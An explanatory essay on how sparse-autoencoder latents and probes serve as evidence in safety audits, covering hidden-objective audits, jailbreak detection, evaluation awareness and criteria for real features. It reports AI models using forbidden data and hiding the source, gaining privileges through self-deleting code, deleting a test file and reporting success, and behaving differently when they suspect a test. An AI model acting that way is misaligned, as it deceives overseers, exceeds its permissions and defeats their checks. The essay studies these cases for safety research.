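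## Features as evidence in safety audits of language models

Safety auditors rarely have evidence as detailed as a complementation test would provide. They usually have a record of what a model did, some latents that were active at the time, and a label for each latent. An auditor might conclude from these that something relevant happened inside the model, that the label describes it correctly, or that the model contains nothing else to worry about, but good evidence for one of these conclusions can be poor evidence for another.

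### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Auditors usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an exercise in which the organisers knew the answer. They trained a language model on documents describing invented errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. When they then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, it also began to exploit others that were described only in the documents. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

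Four teams who knew nothing about this objective looked for it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective.

The result shows that an audit can work, but not how much the latents contributed. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the lack of either could explain its failure. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed some teams with the data but no SAE, and others with an SAE but no data.

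Latents could help in such an audit even if they were not units of the model. Suppose an auditor notices a latent that is active on text about reward models, looks up the training documents that activate it most, and finds the descriptions of the errors. The documents are then the evidence, and they would still be evidence if a larger dictionary replaced that latent with five narrower ones.

The organisers had planted the objective, so they could confirm that the three teams had described it correctly, but not that the teams had found everything, since training might also have produced unintended objectives. A planted objective may also be unusually easy to find. This model's training data included many documents about the errors it exploited, whereas the training data of a model that picked up a bad objective by accident might not describe that objective at all.

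### Probes for harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the narrower task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared SAE classifiers with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The SAE classifiers could use only one or a few latents.

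The team expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe might learn accidental differences between the two sets of examples, while a few latents for concepts such as violence might capture only what mattered. The training set had 4,046 requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Another 3,850 requests came from different sources and included unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests also contained harmful text and, for example, asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

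Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9 percent of the time. The best single latent could not separate even the training examples properly. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

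The SAE had also lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on new requests of the familiar kind but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, so a test on familiar requests alone would have missed most of the drop.

This does not settle whether the model has a feature for harmful intent. The team thought the SAE might have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The linear probe's success doesn't settle it either, because a probe can be highly accurate even if the model never uses the information it detects (Naseem, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*).

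A developer can use the direction to screen requests if it sorts them correctly, whether or not it is a unit. Labelled examples make it easy to measure how well it sorts them, at least for the kinds of harm and jailbreak they include. Even a probe that does well on these examples can raise too many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the probe catches 99 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless requests, about 1,000 of its roughly 1,100 alarms will be false.

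The latents did help find faults in the data. One of those that best separated the two original sets seemed to respond to question marks, and when the team checked the examples, only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too. The team could confirm the fault from the examples without establishing that the model has a question-mark unit. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but got similar results with simpler methods.

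Subhash and Josh's attempts to find conditions that favour SAE classifiers were also disappointing. Their summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones, with no consistent advantage for SAE classifiers even in difficult conditions. The DeepMind team also cites work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

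Smith and colleagues did not think their own result alone justified a change of direction. But other researchers had reported poor results for steering and for removing knowledge from models, and the team thought that a major advance in interpretability should beat simple methods more easily. They made research on improving SAEs a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including comparisons between models and the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where an auditor doesn't yet know what to train a probe to find.

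### Latents during a cover-up

Developers publish *system cards*, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several cases in which researchers used latents to interpret misbehaviour. They also used an *activation verbalizer*, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

In one case, an early version of the model was working on a problem whose answer was in database records it had been told not to read. While fixing something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted it without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

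Latents labelled as related to cheating and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-up, but an auditor did not need them to detect it because the model had written down its reason for widening the margin. The researchers did rely on the latents to judge the search. No worrying latent was active when the model wrote it, and they took this as a sign that it was a genuine accident. Any inference from inactive latents depends on the dictionary having a reliable latent for the behaviour in question, which here is planning to look at forbidden records.

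The latents' labels may also be too specific. When the model described its actions as unintentional, latents labelled as rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. But if the search really was an accident, the explanation was at least partly true. The latents might respond to any text in which someone makes excuses, honest or not.

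In the other case, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave a plausible technical reason for the removal, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote the code.

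The latents could add evidence here because the visible text contained an innocent explanation. But code that gains forbidden privileges and then deletes itself looks like malware whatever its author intends, so a latent that recognises malware would also be active. To test the label, researchers could compare the same clean-up code in sessions where the model has something to hide and sessions where it does not. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version of the model.

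### A label that covered two roles

Anthropic tested some labels by steering. In one session, the model had kept searching for login credentials it was not supposed to use. When researchers suppressed a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. Moderate amplification also reduced the searching, because the model more often declined to continue. In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, and stronger amplification led to refusals.

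The researchers think the latent represents both a risky action and its badness. At low strength it might introduce the idea of the action, while at high strength it might trigger a refusal. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it makes the latent a poor alarm, because its activation doesn't show whether the model is about to do something dangerous or refuse to.

Latents were less helpful for explaining where the bad behaviour came from. The final stages of training had made the model more likely to cheat at tasks and to exceed its instructions. Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular latents, but the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so what researchers learn by steering a latent at one stage may not hold at a later one. In some cases, Anthropic found a cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the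 bad behaviour, a method that doesn't depend on any view about the model's units. These searches showed that training had directly rewarded something very similar.

### A latent that was missing

In a training session, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

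The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10 percent of the tokens and included a worry about losing marks for deleting tests. The model's own text never mentioned grading. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions were so persistent, and suspected that their SAE was too small to learn the relevant latent.

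They may be right, but the model's instructions had stated that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. The verbalizer might have turned this information into a plausible story about what the model was thinking. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, warns that the verbalizer can make things up. Repetition across tokens is also weak evidence, since a tool with this fault could make the same mistake on every token.

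Either way, one of the two tools misrepresented the session. If the verbalizer was right, the dictionary lacked a latent for something the model represented for much of the task, and auditors should be less reassured when worrying latents are inactive elsewhere. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did. Researchers could test this by suppressing the relevant activations and checking whether the model still deletes the file.

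### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Tests of behaviour are less informative if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic calls this recognition *evaluation awareness* and tries to detect it even when the model's output does not mention it. For Mythos Preview, researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in the remaining simulated conversations.

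They found no sign of awareness in 83.0 percent of the replies and ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent. The other 7.6 percent showed awareness, which the model usually did not express. In one conversation, the model refused to help someone buy enriched uranium and discussed only the danger of nuclear weapons, but the verbalizer's output described the situation as a safety evaluation.

As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company. Only seven (about 0.3 percent) showed unexpressed awareness, so the verbalizer evidently does not report a test everywhere. But the simulated conversations involved subjects such as weapons and suicide, which seldom come up in coding. These subjects are common in safety evaluations, which might be part of why its output mentions such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that the false alarm rate could be higher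 in more serious real conversations. Comparing real and simulated conversations on the same subjects would be a better control.

A second method, a difference-in-means probe, gave only limited support. The researchers built it from prompts that openly described a test and otherwise similar prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The researchers presented four conversations that both methods had flagged. The agreement makes those cases more convincing, but because they were chosen for it, they don't show how reliable either method is in general.

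### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic tried to reduce evaluation awareness in an early version of the model to find out whether it affects behaviour. Researchers built three directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognised a test with agents that did not, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted agents that behaved differently when observed with agents that behaved the same either way. They then steered the model away from each direction separately.

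The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, which is some evidence that the directions had the right labels. Its behaviour also became moderately worse, mainly because it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports similarly modest effects in earlier models, but a larger rise in deception in Claude Opus 4.7.

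The researchers also steered with directions made from unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. These had smaller effects or no clear effect, so the main result was not just due to disturbing the activations. But these controls do not rule out the possibility that steering impaired the model's recognition of harm. Requests that look like safety tests are often harmful, so a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this request is harmful". Steering away from the first could then make the model worse at recognising harm, and it would comply with more harmful requests even if its behaviour had never depended on whether it was being tested. A better control would use a direction that concerns harm but not testing.

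The experiment could also underestimate the effect, because the model might represent being tested in ways that the three directions do not capture. For the experiment to be informative, steering must remove most of the model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing its other relevant judgements, which is difficult to establish without an independent way to measure the suspicion. The directions do not have to be basic units of the model.

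### Evidence from newer models

Later system cards contain similar evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. In that month's card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

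For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a more demanding measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

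These figures are not comparable with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which is a share of replies. If every reply had an independent 7.6 percent chance of showing awareness, more than half of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one reply that showed it.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it improves or worsens it. This gap is serious because only an intervention could show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

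Researchers can also intervene without looking inside the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

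This is direct evidence, independent of any latent or label, that being told about a test can change what the model does, at least on that task. It cannot show how often the model suspects a test that nobody has mentioned, and internal evidence could still help with that. On other tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its solutions. Comparing the model's statements with its code showed that the automatic graders were right to mark these attempts as cheating, although this had seemed like a mistake at first.

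Evidence about behaviour also led Anthropic to change its overall assessment. In September 2026, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

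## Criteria for a real feature and what safety claims need

An auditor who relies on a latent has to decide how much evidence would justify treating it as a real unit of the network. The experiments on networks and the history of the gene suggest seven criteria, each of which needs a different kind of study:

1. The unit recurs when researchers repeat the search. They can train many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds, dictionary sizes and texts.
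2. It does better than random controls. They can apply the same method to networks with random weights and compare the results with partly random dictionaries.
3. Independent methods find it. A method that does not start from an SAE, such as decomposing the weights, should pick out the same unit.
4. The network uses it at normal strength. Swapping experiments are the best test, because both values of the latent come from the network itself.
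5. It is projectible, so what researchers learn from some inputs holds for new ones. They can test predictions on kinds of text that they did not use to find or label the unit.
6. Neither splitting nor merging it explains more. They can compare how well broader and narrower units predict the results of new interventions.
7. Its label survives attempts to refute it. They can look for inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive, and for inputs that activate the unit but fit a rival label better.

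### How a false unit can pass most of the tests

A latent could meet five of the seven criteria without being one of the network's units. In a network that reads colour and shape separately, a merged latent such as "blue square" could recur with every seed because the sparsity penalty favours it. It could beat random controls because the network has learned about colours and shapes. It would be active on new pictures of blue squares, its label would be accurate, and swapping it for "red circle" would change the output correctly.

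Studying the weights could expose the mistake by showing that later layers read the two directions separately. Comparing the latent with narrower units could also expose it, because only separate units for colour and shape could predict what the network does with a combination of the two that was missing from the SAE's training data.

What a failure means also depends on the criterion. A latent that changes with the seed may be an arbitrary division of a space that the network does use, so the failure is mainly evidence against the latent's boundaries. A latent with the wrong label may still be a real unit, like the "coffee" latent that seemed to respond to the letters "coff". But a latent that the network never uses cannot be a unit of its computation, however often it recurs. Use is therefore the closest to a necessary condition, although a single ablation with no effect does not show that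 a latent is unused, because the network may have a backup.

A repeated search should also vary the analyst's choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how they reach decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. To test whether this evidence would hold up under a different analyst, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven settings of a circuit search, using only values from published implementations. The median overlap between the resulting circuits was 4 percent, or about eight shared parts for two circuits of 100 parts each. Different parts can sometimes do the same job, but the circuits' functions also agreed barely more often than chance. A company could therefore file an honest account of one analysis that another competent analyst would contradict.

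Random controls matter more as dictionaries grow. If 1 percent of spurious latents pass a test, a dictionary with 16,000 spurious latents will produce 160 false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes using *knockoffs*, artificial variables that resemble the real ones but have no connection of their own to the outcome. If 1,000 latents and 100 knockoffs pass the same threshold, about a tenth of the accepted latents are probably spurious. This limits how many latents pass by chance, but "blue square" would still pass, since its relation to the outcome is not due to chance.

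It can be hard to tell whether two methods are independent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how to work out a latent's role from the weights, by comparing its directions with the parts of the model that it reads from and writes to. This needs no example texts or labels from a language model, so it is a good check on the label. But it starts from a latent that an SAE has already found, so it is not an independent check on where one unit ends and another begins.

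### Published checklists

Hu and colleagues draw five principles from the history of neuroscience. Researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis, show that the network uses the information a unit carries, identify the unit's function, work out how units depend on one another, and look for what stays the same across conditions. A further principle, that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, applies to all five.

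These principles are more demanding than the seven criteria in one respect. Hu and colleagues would have researchers state a latent's proposed function in advance and predict which later quantities should change and which should not. A latent could meet all seven criteria while its exact function remained unknown. For example, removing it might spoil an answer because it carries the answer, or because it switches on another part that does. Hu and colleagues also treat a failed test as a reason to reconsider the unit. If individual latents change with the seed but the space they span does not, the space may be the better unit. However, the principles do not include a specific test for labels or require random controls.

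The *Case Study* of SAE features on the website Mechanistic Validity is more detailed, applying 27 criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. It concludes that most latents are only proposed units, while the strongest have some suggestive causal evidence. The main gaps are that other methods have not confirmed the latents, that different training runs find different ones, and that researchers rarely rule out other labels. These correspond to three of the seven criteria. The verdict on repeated training seems too harsh for some dictionaries, since about half of the latents in one GPT-2 dictionary reappeared in almost all of 95 others.

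The pharmacological criteria usefully add a check for side effects, which interventions on latents can have just as drugs do. An experimenter who suppresses a "deception" latent should test whether the intervention works and also whether it has made the model less fluent or less accurate. The seven criteria leave out side effects because a unit can be real and still have many effects, but side effects matter a great deal to anyone who wants to remove the unit.

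Joshi and colleagues focus on the claims that researchers make about units. They distinguish three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: researchers can tell from certain activations whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt that tricked the model into complying, a certain change would have made it refuse.

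Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Under their checklist, researchers should state what they measured, which level their evidence reaches and which level their claim needs. They should also list the explanations they have not ruled out, the variations they tried and the cases to which the claim applies.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about 54 percent could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. An AI model coded the claims with human oversight. When seven models coded the same claims from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Part of the difficulty is that words like "encodes" are ambiguous. Under the study's coding rules, "encodes" is among the strongest claims, but the paper's checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. The pilot is better evidence that the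 field's language is unclear than that half of its claims are exaggerated.

Two other frameworks include *completeness*, which is a property of a whole set of units. Barez and colleagues list it alongside stability, causal validity, usefulness to people and whether a method gives credit to the right parts. Zhang and Wang require a dictionary to cover every relevant concept, with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent. It should also have no latents that never activate, and only a few that are active at once. They regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for causal use. They estimate completeness from how well the SAE reconstructs activations, but the tests with planted features showed that reconstruction is a poor substitute for it.

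### Where the comparison with genes holds

The history of the gene most strongly supports the criterion of independent methods. Work with microscopes confirmed the order of genes that Morgan's group had inferred from crosses and corrected the distances between them. The history also supports projectibility, since geneticists could use their maps to predict the results of untried crosses. It supports random controls too, since the favourite candidate genes for depression were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

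Benzer's work suggests that being divisible does not by itself disqualify a unit. Mutation and recombination could divide a cistron, but the cistron was still the right unit for explaining which mutants could make up for each other's defects. A critic who cites feature splitting as evidence against a feature would likewise need to show that the narrower latents explain the same effects better.

The comparison fails mainly because genes had a material carrier, which biologists could study without referring to any trait. Each new instrument could therefore give them a kind of evidence that breeding experiments could not.

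Interpretability researchers have no hidden material left to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still have to posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Every method works on the same network, so a second method is independent only if it makes different assumptions. Even SAEs and weight decomposition both assume that the network uses only a few units on each input, so any agreement between them could come partly from that assumption.

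A material carrier would not settle whether a feature is the right unit of explanation either. Neurons are physical cells that scientists can study one at a time. But Hu and colleagues describe prefrontal cortex recordings from which researchers could still read information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. So neuroscientists had to find out whether single neurons or whole populations were the right units for their explanation.

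The lack of a carrier matters most for claims that something is absent. If a biologist deletes a known gene from a mouse, sequencing the mouse's DNA can confirm that the gene is gone. This works for a gene-D, where biologists know the sequence, but not for a gene-P, where they know only the trait. Nobody can sequence a person's DNA and conclude that nothing in it raises the risk of depression, because nobody has a complete list of the variants that do. An auditor checking a model for a hidden goal has the same problem, because no known pattern of weights defines one.

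### Scoring the Golden Gate Bridge latent

The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is probably the best-known latent, but the published evidence for it is uneven.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs when the search is repeated | No reported comparison between seeds | Not tested |
| Beats random controls | It responds to pictures as well as words, so it does not just track a repeated token | Probably, but no direct control |
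| Independent methods find it | Its direction promotes words related to the bridge, but the direction comes from the same SAE | Weak |
| The model uses it at normal strength | Researchers steered it at ten times its maximum | Not shown |
| Projectible to new inputs | It responds to pictures, although the SAE trained only on text | Good |
| Neither splitting nor merging explains more | It is weakly active for other landmarks, so it may belong to a broader unit | Unknown |
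| The label survives attempts to refute it | Steering fitted the label, but when the latent is active at all, the text is usually not about the bridge | Holds only for strong activity |

The evidence about activation strength is also inconsistent. According to the *Case Study*, a latent like this has clear effects at about five times its typical strength and produces incoherent text at ten times or more. But in the original experiment, the model described itself as the bridge at ten times the latent's *maximum*, which is higher than ten times its typical strength. These reports don't show where the latent's useful range begins or ends.

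A fairly simple experiment would improve the score. Researchers could suppress the bridge latent at its normal strength and check that answers about the bridge get worse while answers about the Eiffel Tower do not. They could then suppress a latent for the Eiffel Tower and check for the reverse. This result, which neuroscientists call a *double dissociation*, would show that each latent matters for its own subject and that the damage does not come simply from disturbing the network.

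The circles in the small network that adds modulo 113 would score much higher, so the criteria are not impossibly strict. But nobody has met them for a concept as complicated as deception.

### Claims that something is present

An auditor who reports that deception is present in a model could mean that the model represents deception or that it is deceiving someone. The first claim requires a latent whose label has survived serious tests and a result that beats random controls. The second also requires evidence that the model uses the latent when it deceives and that the latent doesn't respond in the same way to fiction or to warnings about fraud.

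Neither claim requires the latent to be indivisible. If a larger dictionary replaces it with separate latents for lying, fraud and withholding information, the auditor has still found deception. The dictionary does not have to be complete, either. A claim of presence is therefore the easiest of the three to support, provided that false alarms are rare.

False alarms matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 5 percent of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit flags 60 percent of these and 2 percent of the other models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have a hidden goal. The audit flags 300 of these and misses 200. It also flags 190 of the 9,500 models without one and clears the other 9,310. About 61 percent of the flagged models (300 of 490) therefore have a hidden goal, compared with about 2.1 percent of the cleared models (200 of 9,510).

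| Hidden goals caught | False alarms | Chance of a hidden goal if flagged | Chance of a hidden goal if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 97% | 2.1% |
| 98% | 2% | 72% | 0.1% |

Reducing an audit's false alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent makes a flag far more convincing but hardly changes how much a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal. That depends almost entirely on what share of hidden goals the audit catches. If it catches only 30 percent, a clean result lowers the chance from 5 percent to 3.6 percent.

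### Claims that something is absent

An auditor can use latents to catch a hidden goal only if the dictionary contains a latent for the goal, the latent becomes active during the tests, and the auditor recognises what it means. If the chances of these are 80, 85 and 90 percent, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the audit will catch about 61 percent of hidden goals. To catch 98 percent with equal chances at each step, each would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A claim that a model has no hidden goal therefore needs a complete dictionary, because even excellent evidence for the latents in the dictionary doesn't help to detect a goal that the dictionary leaves out.

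In a similar example from Barez and colleagues, an analysis covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, but the circuit could be in the other 70 percent. Even in the part they examined, researchers could miss a latent that contributes to deception but has a harmless label. An SAE may also reproduce a model's activations without computing them in the same way, so a mechanism missing from the SAE may still exist in the model. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report exactly where they looked instead of claiming that no deception circuit exists.

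It is also unclear how much of a model researchers would need to understand. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks whether the threshold is 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. They would then have a model they understood completely and would not need to search for a hidden goal.

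The proposal is attractive, but it requires a high standard for calling part of a model "understood". Another participant in the discussion estimated that the best explanations so far account for only 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of a model that they address. Another objection was that the understood part could still carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its latents, or in latents whose labels are not quite accurate.

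An auditor could instead measure what share of hidden goals an audit catches, without first proving that the dictionary is complete. This requires models whose goals are already known. It also requires many planted goals, because an audit that catches only 86 percent of them would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20 in a test. To show with 95 percent confidence that an audit catches at least 98 percent, researchers would need about 150 planted goals without a miss, and the 2025 auditing exercise had only one planted goal.

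The planted goals would also have to resemble the goals that models acquire by accident. Smith and colleagues find that reliably labelled examples are lacking. Without them, the 60 percent in the calculation could easily be 30 percent, and the auditor would not know.

### Claims that something has been removed

It is harder to show that a problem has been removed than that it was never there, because an auditor checking a removal starts with good reason to think the problem existed. Suppose a model has a hidden goal, and an engineer uses a method that removes such goals half the time. If the audit that catches 60 percent of hidden goals then gives a clean result, there is still about a 29 percent chance that the goal remains, because 40 percent of failed removals and 98 percent of successful ones give clean results.

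The situation is worse if the engineer and the auditor rely on the same latent. Suppressing the latent guarantees that the auditor will find nothing, whether or not the goal is gone, so a clean result leaves the chance that the goal remains at about 50 percent. An auditor should therefore check a removal with a method that the engineer did not use.

Barez and colleagues suggest two measures that help to test a removal. *Necessity* is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers disable the part. If a model deceives people in 40 of 100 tests before the change and in 4 afterwards, the necessity score is 0.9. *Specificity* compares this effect with effects on other behaviours:

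$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{size of effect on the target}}{\text{total size of effects on the target and the control behaviours}}$$

If the change also lowers the model's scores on coding and on factual questions by 12 points each, the specificity is 36/(36 + 12 + 12), or 0.6. Researchers can inflate the specificity by choosing controls that the change is unlikely to affect, so they should choose the controls in advance.

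High scores on both measures would not show that the goal was gone. A separate mechanism could have produced the remaining four deceptive answers, and there could be other mechanisms that the tests never triggered. Barez and colleagues give the example of a deception circuit that is reported as completely removed even though a backup pathway has since emerged. Researchers would have to repeat the tests on unfamiliar inputs and after any further training.

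### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think these questions about real units are mostly a distraction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain why they gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They now judge their methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen so that success on them would be evidence of progress towards making AI safe. They think they learned much more about SAEs from such tasks than from trying to improve reconstruction.

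The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers steered the model away from recognising them, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This result is useful whether or not the steering direction is one of the model's basic units.

The pragmatists are largely right about claims of presence, and the probe for harmful requests is another good example. The Sonnet result showed that a score of zero was not good evidence of safety, although the steering itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, as it might have with Mythos Preview.

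Usefulness is a weaker argument for claims that something is absent. The 8 percent was not an upper limit, because the steering only partly reduced the model's recognition of tests. In principle, a pragmatist could rely on an audit with a measured catch rate of 98 percent, even if none of its latents were real units. But researchers would have measured that rate on goals they already knew about, and the auditor wants to find one that nobody knows about. Joshi and colleagues make this objection to pragmatism in general. If auditors knew which units a model uses to pursue goals of any kind, they would have a reason to expect the catch rate to hold for unknown goals too.

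The evidence needed to support a claim of removal depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. If a developer suppresses a latent to stop a chatbot from giving long-winded answers, shorter answers are enough evidence, because users will notice if the problem returns. Observing a change in behavior is not enough for a goal that the model might pursue only in rare circumstances, because the first visible failure could be serious.

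Nanda accepts much of this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He expects neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, but he thinks using both is better because they are likely to make different mistakes. In the invented example, each audit catches 60 percent of hidden goals and flags 2 percent of harmless models. If a model passes two audits whose errors are independent, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. If the second audit uses the same dictionary and makes all the same errors, the chance is 2.1 percent, the same as after one audit.
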